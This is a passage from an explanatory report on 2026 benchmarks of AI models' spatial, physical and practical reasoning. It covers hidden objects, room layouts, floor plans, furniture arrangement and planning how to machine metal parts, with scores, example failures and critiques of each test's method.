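Guo and colleagues also gave four models software tools for enlarging images, measuring them and stepping through videos, and tested them on 388 of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 41.2% to 57.7%, and GPT-6 Astra from 54.4% to 59.3%, the highest score of any combination. Sometimes the tools led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Claude Opus 5 had correctly answered that a hanging light bulb would land behind a man in the photograph if it fell. With tools, it drew a vertical line down the flat image and changed its answer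 because the line passed through the man's head.

### Bookshelves, plough chains and a flag

Three of the questions show the kind of cue people rely on. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got all three questions wrong on every attempt.

The first photograph shows law journals on a library shelf. The question is whether two more white volumes, similar in size to those already there, would fit between a light blue book and the separator. They would fit if the other books were stood upright and pushed along, because some of them lean and the row has a gap between the white and orange books and another just before the separator. The models answered that there was too little space, and GPT-6 Astra explained that the light blue book was almost against the separator. That would be a fair answer if the books had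 to stay where they were. The question doesn't mention moving them, so a model has to think of this itself, as most people would when shelving a book.

In the second, horses are pulling a plough, and the question is whether the chains between them are bearing its weight. A chain straightens under load and sags when slack. According to the reference answer, these chains are straight, so they are loaded. The models answered that the chains hung slack. GPT-6 Astra evidently applied the right rule, because it gave the chains' drooping curve as its reason, but it misjudged their shape. The wording may have encouraged the mistake, since the models were asked to judge by how the chains "are hanging."

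The third question is which way the wind is blowing, judging by a striped flag on a pole. The correct answer is toward the camera, but the models answered right to left. A flag streams downwind from its pole. Its full length is visible when it flies across the picture, but when it flies toward the camera it looks shortened and its loose end is nearer than the pole. A person sees the flag as an object with depth, whereas someone who looked only at which side of the pole the cloth appears on might answer "right to left".

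Elorian chose these examples for its announcement. It published six, and the three models got all of them wrong every time. The examples illustrate the failures but don't show how common each type is.

### Does the test exaggerate the gap?

An answer must meet every point of the rubric, but 71.5% of the questions have only one point, so this rule can lower scores only on the other 28.5%. Even if GPT-6 Astra had failed all of those merely by leaving out a detail, giving it full credit for them would raise its score by at most 28.5 points, to 82.1%, which is still 11 points below the human score. The true effect must be much smaller, because the model surely got some of those questions right and some completely wrong.

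The choice of grader makes little difference. When models from OpenAI and Google regraded five of the models, their ranking stayed the same and no model's score varied by more than 3.6 points between graders.

Some of the reference answers are debatable. One question asks what caused a pile of debris. GPT-6 Astra suggested that an earthquake had toppled gravestones, but the reference answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause. Other questions in the test give credit for the most likely explanation, so a sensible person might offer one here too. Another question, about whether actors in white costumes are touching anyone else, seems to break the test's rule, since a closer look at the picture should settle it. Still, people's answers satisfied the rubrics 93.1% of the time, so faulty questions can explain only a small part of the gap of nearly 40 points.

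Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. Guo and colleagues don't describe doing this, but their selection favors people in another way. All the reviewers had to agree on an answer, which excluded scenes that people interpret differently. The human score would probably be lower without that filter.

Twenty people is a small group, but the standard error of their score is only about one point. They were sure of their answers to 459 questions and unsure about 63, which adds up to 522, so each question apparently received one human answer. The score therefore reflects individual answers, not a majority vote, and can't show whether two people would agree on a question. The participants were also annotators, who probably take more care than the general public. For questions about feelings and intentions, Guo and colleagues advise reading the scores as agreement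 with the annotators' judgment, because people from similar backgrounds may share the same assumptions.

Elorian sells visual models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement says that most models "currently lack fundamental visual skills." But none of the 25 models in the paper is Elorian's, so the company did not use the test to rank itself above its competitors. The questions are public, which lets other researchers check the scores, though the questions may leak into the training data of future models.

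### What is behind the black rectangle?

*Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a single inference about hidden objects. Its benchmark, SCRO-Bench, uses 1,672 photographs of groups of similar objects, such as chairs, bread rolls or tomatoes. A black rectangle covers part of each photograph, and the model must say whether it hides at least one of the objects. The rectangle hides an object in 502 photographs and covers only background in the other 1,170.

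A false positive is a "yes" when the rectangle covers only background, and a false negative is a "no" when it covers an object. The table gives the rates for five people without special training and for some of the eight models, with an average over all eight.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 18.9% | 4.6% |
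| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| Idefics3 | 86.2% | 1.6% |
| Average of eight models | 39.3% | 5.9% |

GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of the eight, misses hidden objects no more often than people do, but it reports objects that aren't there about 30 times as often. In one photograph, chairs form a complete circle and the rectangle lies outside it. A person concludes that no chair is missing because the circle has no gap, but GPT-5.6 Terra answered that the rectangle covered a chair.

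A general tendency to say yes may explain the false positives from Idefics3, which said yes to nearly everything. In three of the other models, the visible objects must account for most of the false positives. When Lin and colleagues showed these models a black rectangle on a blank background, two never claimed that it hid an object, and the third, Qwen3-VL, did so 11% of the time, compared with 41% on the photographs.

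In another experiment, Lin and colleagues drew 25 balls in a five-by-five square and placed the rectangle outside it. When the rectangle was 50 pixels from the balls, the three models said that it hid another ball 86%, 85% and 45% of the time. At 300 pixels, these rates fell to 4%, 1% and zero. The models seem to follow a rule that more of the same is probably nearby, without checking whether the arrangement is already complete. This works like a surface heuristic, except that the cue is nearby objects instead of familiar wording.

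Other results complicate this explanation. Changing the rectangle from black to red cut Qwen3-VL's false positives from 41% to 19%, although the color gives no information about what is behind it. All three models made fewer false positives with every other color than with black. Photographs with a hidden object may also be easier than those without one. The rectangle counts as covering an object if it overlaps any part of it, so the rest of the object may remain visible and reveal the answer, a clue that is missing when nothing is hidden.

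The models did better when the prompt reminded them to consider gaps and complete arrangements. With this advice, Qwen3-VL's false positives fell from 41% to 21%, but the other two models' barely changed. Qwen3-VL could evidently use this information but often didn't unless prompted. However, the advice was quite specific and warned against the mistake that the test measures.

These results are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Six of the eight models are small and open, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 22.7% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score.

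### Predicting the result of a change

A robot that has to pull an envelope from under a book must foresee that the cup on top of the book will move too. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) use this example in *SpaceCast-Bench* to explain why models need to predict changes as well as describe what is there. Their benchmark, from Zhejiang University, has 3,862 multiple-choice questions about 182 real indoor scenes. The model sees photographs of a room, usually from several positions. Most questions then describe a change, such as moving a table 1.5 meters north, and ask where one object would be in relation to another. The model never sees the room after the change.

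Li, Su and colleagues calculated the answers from three-dimensional scans of the rooms, and at least two people checked every question. Twelve volunteers scored 87.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of 21 models, scored 58.0%, and guessing would score 25.9%. After the usual adjustment for guessing, the scores are about 83% for people and 43% for the model. Six models trained specifically for spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to chance.

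Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 67% on questions about the room as it was, 69% when the whole room turned around the camera, and 45% when a single object moved or disappeared. Turning the whole room may be easier than moving one object because everything keeps its position relative to everything else, so the model can rotate the original direction by the same angle. Moving one table changes its position relative to some objects but not others, since anything on the table moves with it.

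In one example, models moved a table but forgot the computer mouse on top of it. Yet when asked directly which objects would move along with another, Qwen3.7-Plus chose exactly the right set 80% of the time. As with the cockroach in the wine glass, the hard part for models is noticing without being prompted. Models also did much better when they received the objects' positions as text, with the commercial models in that experiment gaining an average of 31 points.

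The benchmark is only partly a test of everyday ability. Some questions ask for a direction from an object's "separately frozen facing frame," but people don't normally describe furniture that way. The changes follow geometry alone, so nothing falls, bends or slides, and the test measures little of intuitive physics. The 21 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Opus or Fable model. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 21 points lower than GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Sixth Sense, so 58.0% may well understate what the strongest models could do in October 2026.

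Training on similar questions makes a large difference. Li, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on about 12,000 questions of the same types about other rooms. Its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than any of the 21 models scored. On six other tests of spatial and physical reasoning, its average rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, so most of what it learned was specific to this kind of question.

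## Can they reason about the layout of rooms and other spaces?

Researchers test AI models on three kinds of layout task: reading a complete layout, such as a floor plan; reconstructing one from partial views, as a person does when walking around a new flat; and producing one that meets certain constraints, such as an arrangement of furniture. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

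### Reading a layout

*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) gives models each room as text, without pictures. The text lists the coordinates, in meters, of the corners of the walls and of every piece of furniture. Models in SpaceCast-Bench did much better when they received positions in this form, so the format should suit them. Of the 2,000 rooms, 200 come from scenes that people designed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the rest. Models answer eight questions about each room, 16,000 in all, and a program calculates the right answers from the coordinates.

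Fifteen models took the test, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The best overall was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with 75.5%. The table gives its percentage scores for each kind of question and shows how GPT-4.1 did when it could write and run Python code.

| Question | gpt-oss-120b, generated living rooms | gpt-oss-120b, human-designed rooms | GPT-4.1, human-designed rooms | GPT-4.1 with Python, human-designed rooms |
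|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two objects | 99.3 | 78.5 | 56.0 | 99.0 |
| Direction from one object to another | 97.3 | 74.0 | 55.0 | 96.0 |
| What lies on the line between two objects | 94.0 | 70.0 | 46.5 | 86.5 |
| How far an object can slide | 89.8 | 60.5 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Whether a new object would fit | 89.0 | 85.0 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Free floor area | 83.3 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 |
| A path that stays clear of everything | 66.0 | 33.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
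| Largest empty rectangle | 28.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

Distances and directions were easy in the generated rooms, where every object is a rectangle parallel to the walls. The human-designed rooms contain irregular shapes, and models often miscalculated the center of a shape. The last three questions were much harder. Apart from free floor area in kitchens, average scores ranged from about 5% to 45%.

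The mistakes about free floor area come closest to a lapse of common sense. A television on a TV stand takes up no extra floor, but models often subtracted the area of both. GPT-4.1 got 93% of these questions right for kitchens, which have few overlapping objects, but 14% for living rooms.

Running code almost eliminated errors in measuring distance. It also raised GPT-4.1's score on whether an object would fit from 29% to 90%, after adjusting for guessing, which gets about half the answers right. But GPT-4.1's scores on paths and empty rectangles fell because it wrote programs that used the wrong method. One program found an empty rectangle of 5.57 square meters when there was room for one of 7.57. A second program counted touching another object as a collision, so it calculated that a dishwasher could not move when it could slide 1.96 meters.

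In the generated rooms, code also lowered GPT-4.1's scores on sliding objects (from 56.5% to 48%) and free floor area (from 41% to 28.5%). The smaller GPT-4.1-mini also got worse at sliding objects (from 70% to 59.5%) but improved slightly on free floor area (from 24.5% to 27.5%). Rodionov and colleagues conclude that models need better spatial reasoning to answer the harder questions, and that more exact arithmetic can't provide it.

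Rodionov and colleagues also swapped the names of the furniture without changing any positions. Scores on some questions barely changed, but gpt-oss-120b's score on sliding objects fell from 60.5% to 40%. They suspect that when a chair-shaped object was labeled "sofa", the model sometimes looked for an object shaped like a sofa. If so, it was using the name as a shortcut, although the coordinates contained everything it needed.

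These scores probably understate what the models could do even in 2025. GPT-5 was limited to 4,096 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of tokens on half of its questions. There is no human score to compare them with. Most people could see from a drawing whether a path is clear, but few could work it out from a list of coordinates.

### Reconstructing an apartment from photographs

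Early results on navigation were poor. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) concluded that it does not yet. They tested large-scale mapping, reasoning about shapes, and spatial attention and memory, and models performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. In *Blueprint-Bench*, Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (September 2025) asked models to turn photographs of apartments into floor plans. Most models' plans were no better than random ones, and people's were far better.

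The current version of that test is Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026. An AI agent receives about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and draws a floor plan showing the rooms, how they connect and their relative sizes. No photograph shows the whole apartment, so the agent has to recognize, for example, that a doorway in a photograph of the kitchen also appears in a photograph of the hall, at the far end. The agent works through 50 apartments in turn and keeps a notepad, where it can record methods that worked and patterns that apartments tend to follow.

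Half of the score is the overlap between the room-to-room connections in the agent's plan and those in the real apartment. The overlap is the number of connections that appear in both plans, divided by the number of different connections that appear in either. Suppose an apartment has a hall with four connections, to the kitchen, bathroom, living room and bedroom. The agent also draws four connections, but it connects the bedroom to the living room instead of the hall. Three connections are in both plans and there are five different ones in total, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. The misplaced door counts twice, as a missing connection and as an invented one.

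The rest of the score depends on the number of doors in each room (20%), how densely connected the plan is (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and orientation (5%). The agent's plan of the small flat has the right number of rooms, the right number of doors and the right density. It would score between 0.55 and 0.80 in total, depending on the doors in each room and the orientation.

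Andon Labs then rescales the scores so that a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score of 0.586. Gemini 4 Argon had scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon.

A score of 0.586 means that the plans are, on average, 58.6% of the way from random to perfect, not that 58.6% of them are correct. If a random plan scored 0.30 before rescaling, 0.586 would correspond to a raw score of 0.71, which is within the range for the small flat with one misplaced door. People and the best model both make mistakes of this kind.

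The tie is also less exact than it looks, because people did only 12 of the 50 apartments, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest. The notepad could help an agent by improving its method or by giving it a record of what a typical apartment looks like. An agent that knows bathrooms usually open off the hall can guess some connections without finding them in the photographs, though people can do this too.

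Epoch AI describes the benchmark as a test of whether agents can build "a coherent spatial model of an apartment", but the score covers only part of such a model. The agents draw relative room sizes, but none of the six parts of the score measures them. The scoring also ignores rotation and reflection, so a perfect mirror image of the apartment would get full marks. When the test came out, all the models were about 90% accurate on the number of rooms. The weaker ones mainly failed to work out which rooms connect.

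*IDEAL-Bench* (Cai, Zhou et al., 2026) measures the sizes and positions that this score leaves out. A model sees one computer-generated picture of a furnished room and must give the position, dimensions and orientation of every visible object. A program compares these figures with the true ones. It also moves the original objects to the positions the model gave and renders the room again from the same viewpoint. Another model then compares the two pictures.

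The strongest of 15 models scored 62.1 out of 100 in July 2026. All 15 were much better at recognizing objects than at measuring them. The task is hard partly because a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same size in a single picture. People can tell them apart by using the known sizes of things like doors and chairs, but they might also be bad at giving coordinates in meters.

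### Locally right and globally wrong

Producing a layout is harder to mark than reading one because there may be many good answers. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, dealt with this by having models produce something a program can check, such as a list of coordinates or a sequence of moves. The program tests whether the result meets all the constraints, or a simulator runs it to see what happens. The 22 tasks contain 285 items, which Vira and Harris divide into three levels:

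- Axiomatic tasks require a model to work out an exact structure from rules or points. In one, it must place two lines in a square so that they cut it into specified shapes.
- Constructive tasks require it to build an object that meets constraints on the whole. For example, it may have to fill cells of a cube so that the object casts a complete shadow in each of three directions.
- Planning tasks require a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. One is to reshape a landscape so that rain collects in particular places.

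Accuracy fell from each level to the next for all three models, which had no tools in this part of the study.

| Level | Items | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | 75 | 49.3% | 81.3% | 74.7% |
| Constructive | 171 | 30.2% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
| Planning | 39 | 27.5% | 39.0% | 50.0% |

The second drop depends heavily on one task. All three models scored zero on the nine items about leveling terrain with explosives. Without those items, GPT-5.2 would score 65% on planning, well above its score on the constructive level, and Gemini would score about 51%, almost the same as its constructive score. The drop from the first level to the second is larger and is based on many more items.

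Vira and Harris had another OpenAI model sort the failures by type. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most common type was an answer whose parts each made sense but didn't fit together. In one attempt at the divided square, the model reasoned correctly about how many pieces the lines would make but produced a four-sided piece where the task required a five-sided one. By contrast, in 68% of GPT-5.2's failures without tools, it gave up or returned an empty answer.

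Python and web search raised the overall scores by only three to nine points. They helped all three models on the constructive tasks, where code can do the calculations and check the constraints. On planning, Gemini gained 24 points but the other two models lost about eight each. Similarly, in FloorplanQA, code helped with measurement but often made planning worse.

Much of this has little to do with common sense, since most adults would also struggle to fill a cube so that it casts three complete shadows. The models date from late 2025, and there is no human score. But the same kind of error also occurs in ordinary rooms. *Co-DSL* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a program specifying how furniture should be arranged, and a solver finds positions that satisfy it. For a bedroom with a bed in one corner and a desk in another, the solver satisfied every stated constraint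 but put a bookshelf directly in front of the door.

The system's library had no rule about leaving room to walk, so the solver couldn't reject that layout. Its designers could add one, but other unstated expectations would remain. When a user asked for a bedroom with a queen bed, a chair and clear walking paths, the system produced a mostly empty room that met the request. People furnishing a bedroom know without being told that they should be able to get into it and that it should look lived in.

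### Furnishing a room

*GREP* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models respect such expectations when they place the furniture themselves. It is the most informative recent test of room arrangement. A model reads a description of a room and lists what should go in it. A program picks matches from a library of 3D objects, and the model then gives each one a position, size and direction. The model gets one attempt and never sees the result.

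An AI evaluator, GPT-5.6 Sol, uses measurements and images taken from different angles to check each room for three kinds of fault. Physical faults include objects that overlap, float or stick out of the room. Visual faults are clashes of style or scale. Human-use faults make the room awkward to live in, such as a desk chair that faces the wrong side of the desk, or two facing chairs with no space for anyone's legs. Human-use faults count for 52% of the overall score, physical faults for 38% and visual faults for 10%.

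The models furnished 20 spaces without walls and ten floor plans with 31 rectangular rooms. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the eight models.

| Model | Overall, no walls | Human use, no walls | Overall, with walls | Human use, with walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 57.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.9 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 64.0 |
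| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| HY4 Preview | 61.8 | 61.4 | 54.2 | 47.9 |

A model's physical and practical sense can differ widely. In the open spaces, Claude Opus 5 had the highest physical score of any model, 90.3, but scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra on human use. Its objects stood where they should without colliding, but people would have had more trouble using them than the objects in GPT-6 Astra's layouts.

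Seven of the eight models scored lower on human use in the rooms with walls, and Claude Opus 5 scored 15 points lower. Walls limit where things can go, and people have to be able to reach the doors. But the two sets contain different rooms, so the walls may not be the only reason for the drop. *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space* (2026) also reports middling results for general-purpose models on 60 rooms from real homes. The models almost always produced a layout that the software could read, but the best of them, Gemini 3.1, had a mean quality score of only 0.614.

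The GREP scores are not percentages of correctly placed furniture. For each type of fault, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − 0.4P) × (1 − B/N)⁴

where P is the penalty for the worst fault, B is the total penalty over all objects, and N is the number of objects. A minor fault has a penalty of 0.4 and a serious one has a penalty of 1. If one object in a room of 20 is awkward to use, the room scores 100 × 0.84 × 0.98⁴, or about 77. If that object is impossible to use, the score is 100 × 0.6 × 0.95⁴, or about 49. The human-use score averages two such scores, one for whether things are usable and one for whether they are in sensible places. GPT-6 Astra's 80.9 is therefore about what a room of 20 objects would get with one or two minor faults. That is a livable room, but it needs some rearranging.

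Cao and colleagues checked the evaluator against five computer graphics researchers, who compared six of the open spaces in pairs. The evaluator agreed with the majority on 13 of the 15 pairs, while a simpler AI judge that only looked at an overall picture agreed on 62%. But six spaces is a small sample, and the evaluator was also one of the models being tested. When Claude Fable 5 evaluated six rooms, it ranked them in nearly the same order as the evaluator but scored them five points higher on average. The largest difference, 17 points, was on a room that Claude Fable 5 had furnished, though one case isn't enough to tell whether models favor their own work. Repeating the evaluations can shift the difference between two models by about four points, which is less than GPT-6 Astra's lead of almost eight points in the rooms with walls.

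Nobody had people furnish the same rooms, so the scores rank the models against each other but don't show how the models compare with an ordinary person given the same list of furniture.

### When models get help

Older systems use handwritten rules to guide where a model places objects. In GREP, one of these systems raised GPT-4.1's score from 40.2 to 54.5. But all four that Cao and colleagues tried lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, by 4 to 16 points. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol arranged the chairs around a round table when it worked alone. When it followed LayoutGPT's guidance, it put them in two straight rows, which would suit a long rectangular table.

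Working in many steps seems to help more. In another part of the study, models worked as agents that could search the furniture library, look up dimensions and revise their plans before submitting them, though they still never saw the room. HY4 Preview, which had scored 54.2 in the simple rooms with walls, scored 88.5 as an agent on ten irregular floor plans. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0. The floor plans were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but HY4 Preview's earlier low score was evidently due in part to having only one attempt.

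Cao and colleagues suggest that strict requirements, such as a minimum number of objects, disrupt the plans of stronger models. When they required 20% more furniture, GPT-5.6 Sol's physical score fell from 75.8 to 66.8, while HY4 Preview's hardly changed. But they tested only one strong model this way, on ten floor plans. Two of the other three models improved overall with more furniture, and the third lost about one point.

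Telling a model exactly what is wrong with a room's layout helps it improve the layout. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 three chances to revise each of five rooms. When it received a list of the faults, it changed the layout every time, and its average score rose from 0.585 to 0.676 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one dining room, it separated overlapping chairs. When it received only its score, it changed the layout in five of 15 revisions, and its score didn't improve. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but its behavior fits the pattern in the car wash and hidden-object tests, where models could often use a fact once someone had pointed it out.

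### Drawing a whole house

In October 2026, an architect ran a test that was closer to professional work. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, gave 13 models rough sketches of a simple house and, as a reference, a finished set of construction drawings for a different house. Each model had to produce a complete set of drawings for the sketched house. The floor plans, outside views and roof had to match, so a drawing that looked right by itself could still contradict the others.

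No model released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout. Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, was the only model to correctly draw the roof, which has two different slopes. Its first draft still had mistakes at the edges of the roof, which it corrected after Gallagher marked up the drawings as a senior architect would for a junior colleague. Gallagher judged the final set good enough to obtain a building permit.

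Gallagher gave Claude Opus 5.5 more feedback than any other model, including two rounds of marked-up drawings, because its first draft was the best. The worst models got no feedback, so the finished sets exaggerate the differences between models, and the first drafts are the fairer comparison. The test also covers only one house, and no permit office has judged the result. Still, it shows that by the fall of 2026 a model could keep the plans and outside views of a simple building largely consistent, with an expert there to catch the remaining errors.

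## Can they design a physical part and plan how to make it?

Even a consistent set of drawings can show a part that no one can make. To make a metal part, a machinist has to grip it firmly, reach every surface with a tool and cut it without bending it. Researchers test AI models on planning how to make a part and on designing one with CAD (computer-aided design) software, which engineers use to create exact digital models of parts.

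### A brass part in April 2025

Many precise metal parts begin as a solid bar or block, called stock, and a machinist cuts away whatever isn't part of the design. A lathe spins the stock while a cutting tool moves along it, which produces round shapes. A mill spins the tool while the stock stays clamped, which suits flat faces, slots and holes. Gripping the stock is called workholding. Any grip covers some of the surface, so the machinist often has to stop and grip the part somewhere else to cut the rest.

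Adam Karvonen, in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025), asked models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a lathe and a mill. He is an AI researcher who has machined prototype parts for rocket engines. The part is a rod 3/16 of an inch (just under 5 mm) thick and more than ten times as long. Near one end it has threaded holes and two flat faces on opposite sides. Near the other end, a small hole runs across the rod at right angles to them. Karvonen says most machinists in a prototype shop would consider the job routine.

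Most models misread the part's shape. Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro never gave Karvonen a reasonable description of it. They missed the flat faces or the holes, or described nonexistent holes along the length of the rod. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, though it always missed the rounded corners of the flat faces. Only Gemini's plans reveal much about physical reasoning, because the other models were planning for the wrong part.

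Gemini usually suggested holding the rod in a collet block, which sits in the mill's vise and has a sleeve inside that tightens around a round bar. In the plan, the machinist clamps one end of the rod in the block, cuts the flat faces and threaded holes at the free end, then turns the block 90 degrees and drills the cross-hole. But the cross-hole belongs at the end clamped inside the block.

Turning the block around the rod's axis changes which side of the rod faces up, but not which section is inside the block. If the block covers the first 20 mm of the rod and the hole belongs 5 mm from that end, the drill would hit the block however far the machinist turned it. The machinist has to take the rod out and hold it by a different section.

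Gemini's plans also ignored bending. If one end of a rod is fixed and a tool pushes on the other end with force F, the free end moves by

δ = 64FL³ / (3πEd⁴)

where L is the rod's length, d is its diameter and E is the stiffness of the metal. Machinists usually take special care once a part is more than three times as long as it is thick. With the same thickness and the same force, a rod ten times as long as it is thick bends (10/3)³, or about 37, times as far as one at that limit. It may also vibrate against the tool, which spoils the surface. When Karvonen asked about vibration, Gemini suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end of the part. That is a standard remedy for long parts, but the pressure can make such a thin brass rod bow.

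Karvonen would instead start with a bar 3/4 of an inch thick and cut it to the final diameter in a single deep pass. The tool starts at the free end, so the metal between the tool and the grip is always thick and uncut. The bar is four times as thick as the finished rod, so by the same formula it is 4⁴, or 256, times as stiff. Textbooks usually recommend several light passes, but Karvonen says machinists learn the single-pass method from mentors.

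Only some of these mistakes show a lack of common sense. Nearly all adults know that a long, thin rod bends easily, and could see that a clamp covers the place they need to drill. Knowing whether a thick bar can be cut in one pass takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. Other mistakes on Karvonen's list also reflect a lack of trade experience. Gemini sometimes said that the small starter hole, which stops a drill from wandering on a curved surface, was optional, and it often chose a starter drill so wide that it would hit a nearby shoulder on the part. Karvonen has made the second mistake too. He attributes the models' failures mainly to a lack of training data about physical work.

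The test covers one part, and Karvonen was the only judge of the plans and did not score them. All the models are now more than a year and a half old.

### A lathe test with a marking scheme

In the first half of 2026, Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded the company Amodo, ran a more systematic test, described in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini were given engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. They had to list every operation in order, with the tool and its start and end positions. A program then applied 30 to 50 pass/fail checks to each plan.

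This time the models got a good deal right. They usually put the operations in the correct order, with rough cuts before finishing cuts, and aimed for the middle of the permitted range of sizes. Andy had included one bar of stock as a trap. It was long enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for gripping the bar and cutting off the part, which isn't enough. Every model rejected that bar every time. The models also planned to remove the support from the end of the part before cutting the part free, which Andy calls a common-sense check.

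The models sometimes succeeded on the simpler part. On the harder part, none produced a fully working plan, and they often failed to give an answer the program could score. Claude Opus 4.6 was especially likely to get lost in long reasoning.

Many of the errors were omissions of steps the model had done correctly elsewhere, such as supporting the end of the part or resetting the position display after trimming the end of the bar. The model evidently has the knowledge but doesn't always apply it unprompted. Most models also failed more than half the time to cut a little beyond the end of the part, which requires thinking ahead because the extra length leaves room to separate the part from the bar later. Andy admits that one check, on the choice between a cutting tool and a grooving tool, is "quite picky", and failing it mainly shows a lack of training.

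A plan can pass 95% of the checks and still ruin the part, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the machinist doesn't reset the position display, every later measurement is off by the same amount. With 40 checks, a 95% score means two failures, and either could ruin the part. Some failures are harmless, such as choosing a four-jaw chuck instead of a three-jaw one, which holds the part but takes longer to set up. Andy found that most plans scoring under 100% were true failures.

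If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of 40 checks and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance of passing all 40 (0.95^40). To produce a perfect plan nine times out of ten, it would have to pass each check 99.7% of the time. But errors cluster, because one forgotten support can fail several checks at once. This makes the real chance of a perfect plan higher than 13%, and it means a model could gain many points by learning one habit.

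Andy then let the models review their own plans before submitting them. Some got no advice, some were told in one sentence what to check, and some got 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of this improved the scores. Reminders often helped in the car wash and hidden-object tests, but each of those reminders concerned a single fact, while checking a machining plan means following the part's condition through every operation.

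Both of Andy's parts needed only a lathe, which grips a round bar by one end, so the good results on workholding don't show whether the models would still make the collet-block mistake.

### Simulated milling in November 2026

*MillBill* (2026) is a larger machining test of the newest models. The models had to write the instructions that guide a milling machine's cutter for 100 parts from a public library, 90 of which had to be cut from more than one side. They received an exact three-dimensional design of each part, so they didn't have to interpret a picture, and they could write and run code to calculate the cuts. A simulator then carried out the instructions and measured how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

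The table also includes results for MillBill, a system in which conventional geometry software does all the calculations and a language model can only adjust the choice of operations, tools and cutting settings.

| Method | Surface within 0.1 mm | Cut too deep | Metal left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, own code | 7.9% | 39.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, own code | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, own code | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
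| MillBill software, no language model | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| MillBill software with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

GPT-6 Astra did well given its budget of two dollars per part and the lack of feedback on its programs. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, it scored slightly higher than the full MillBill system, 90.2% against 89.3%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, did worse than leaving the stock uncut, which would have scored 10.6%. The same model seems excellent as part of MillBill, but MillBill's software scores almost as well without it.

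As with Andy's checks, these averages don't measure how many parts would be usable. A part with 94% of its surface correct might lack a hole. A machinist can remove leftover metal with another pass but can't repair a cut that is too deep.

The frontier models made most of their errors in positioning the cutter, especially when the part lay on its side. To cut from a new side, a model has to convert every coordinate to match the part's new orientation, and one wrong sign can put a hole on the opposite face. The conversion involves spatial reasoning, but few adults could do it without training.

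The simulator also doesn't model the two things that Gemini got wrong in 2025: bending or vibration, and how the machine grips the part. A plan could therefore clamp the surface it has to cut and still get full marks. Six of the 100 parts are too long for a typical machine, but the simulator accepts them. The results show that frontier models of late 2026 can calculate most of the cuts for an ordinary part, but not whether they would account for a clamp in the way of the drill.

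### Writing a part as code

A language model usually designs a part by writing a program. Many tests use CadQuery, a set of CAD commands for the Python programming language. The program builds the part in steps, much as a designer would with a mouse, and changing one number in the program changes the part. For example, the part might be a plate measuring 150 by 100 by 4 mm, with six evenly spaced holes for M5 screws on a circle 60 mm across. The program first draws the rectangle and extrudes it, stretching the flat shape into a solid 4 mm thick. It then places six circles 30 mm from the center and 60 degrees apart, and cuts them through the plate.

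The request contains almost all the information needed, except that an M5 screw is 5 mm thick and needs a slightly larger hole, typically 5.5 mm, to pass through freely. Many adults would realize that the hole has to be larger than the screw, but the exact figure comes from engineering tables.

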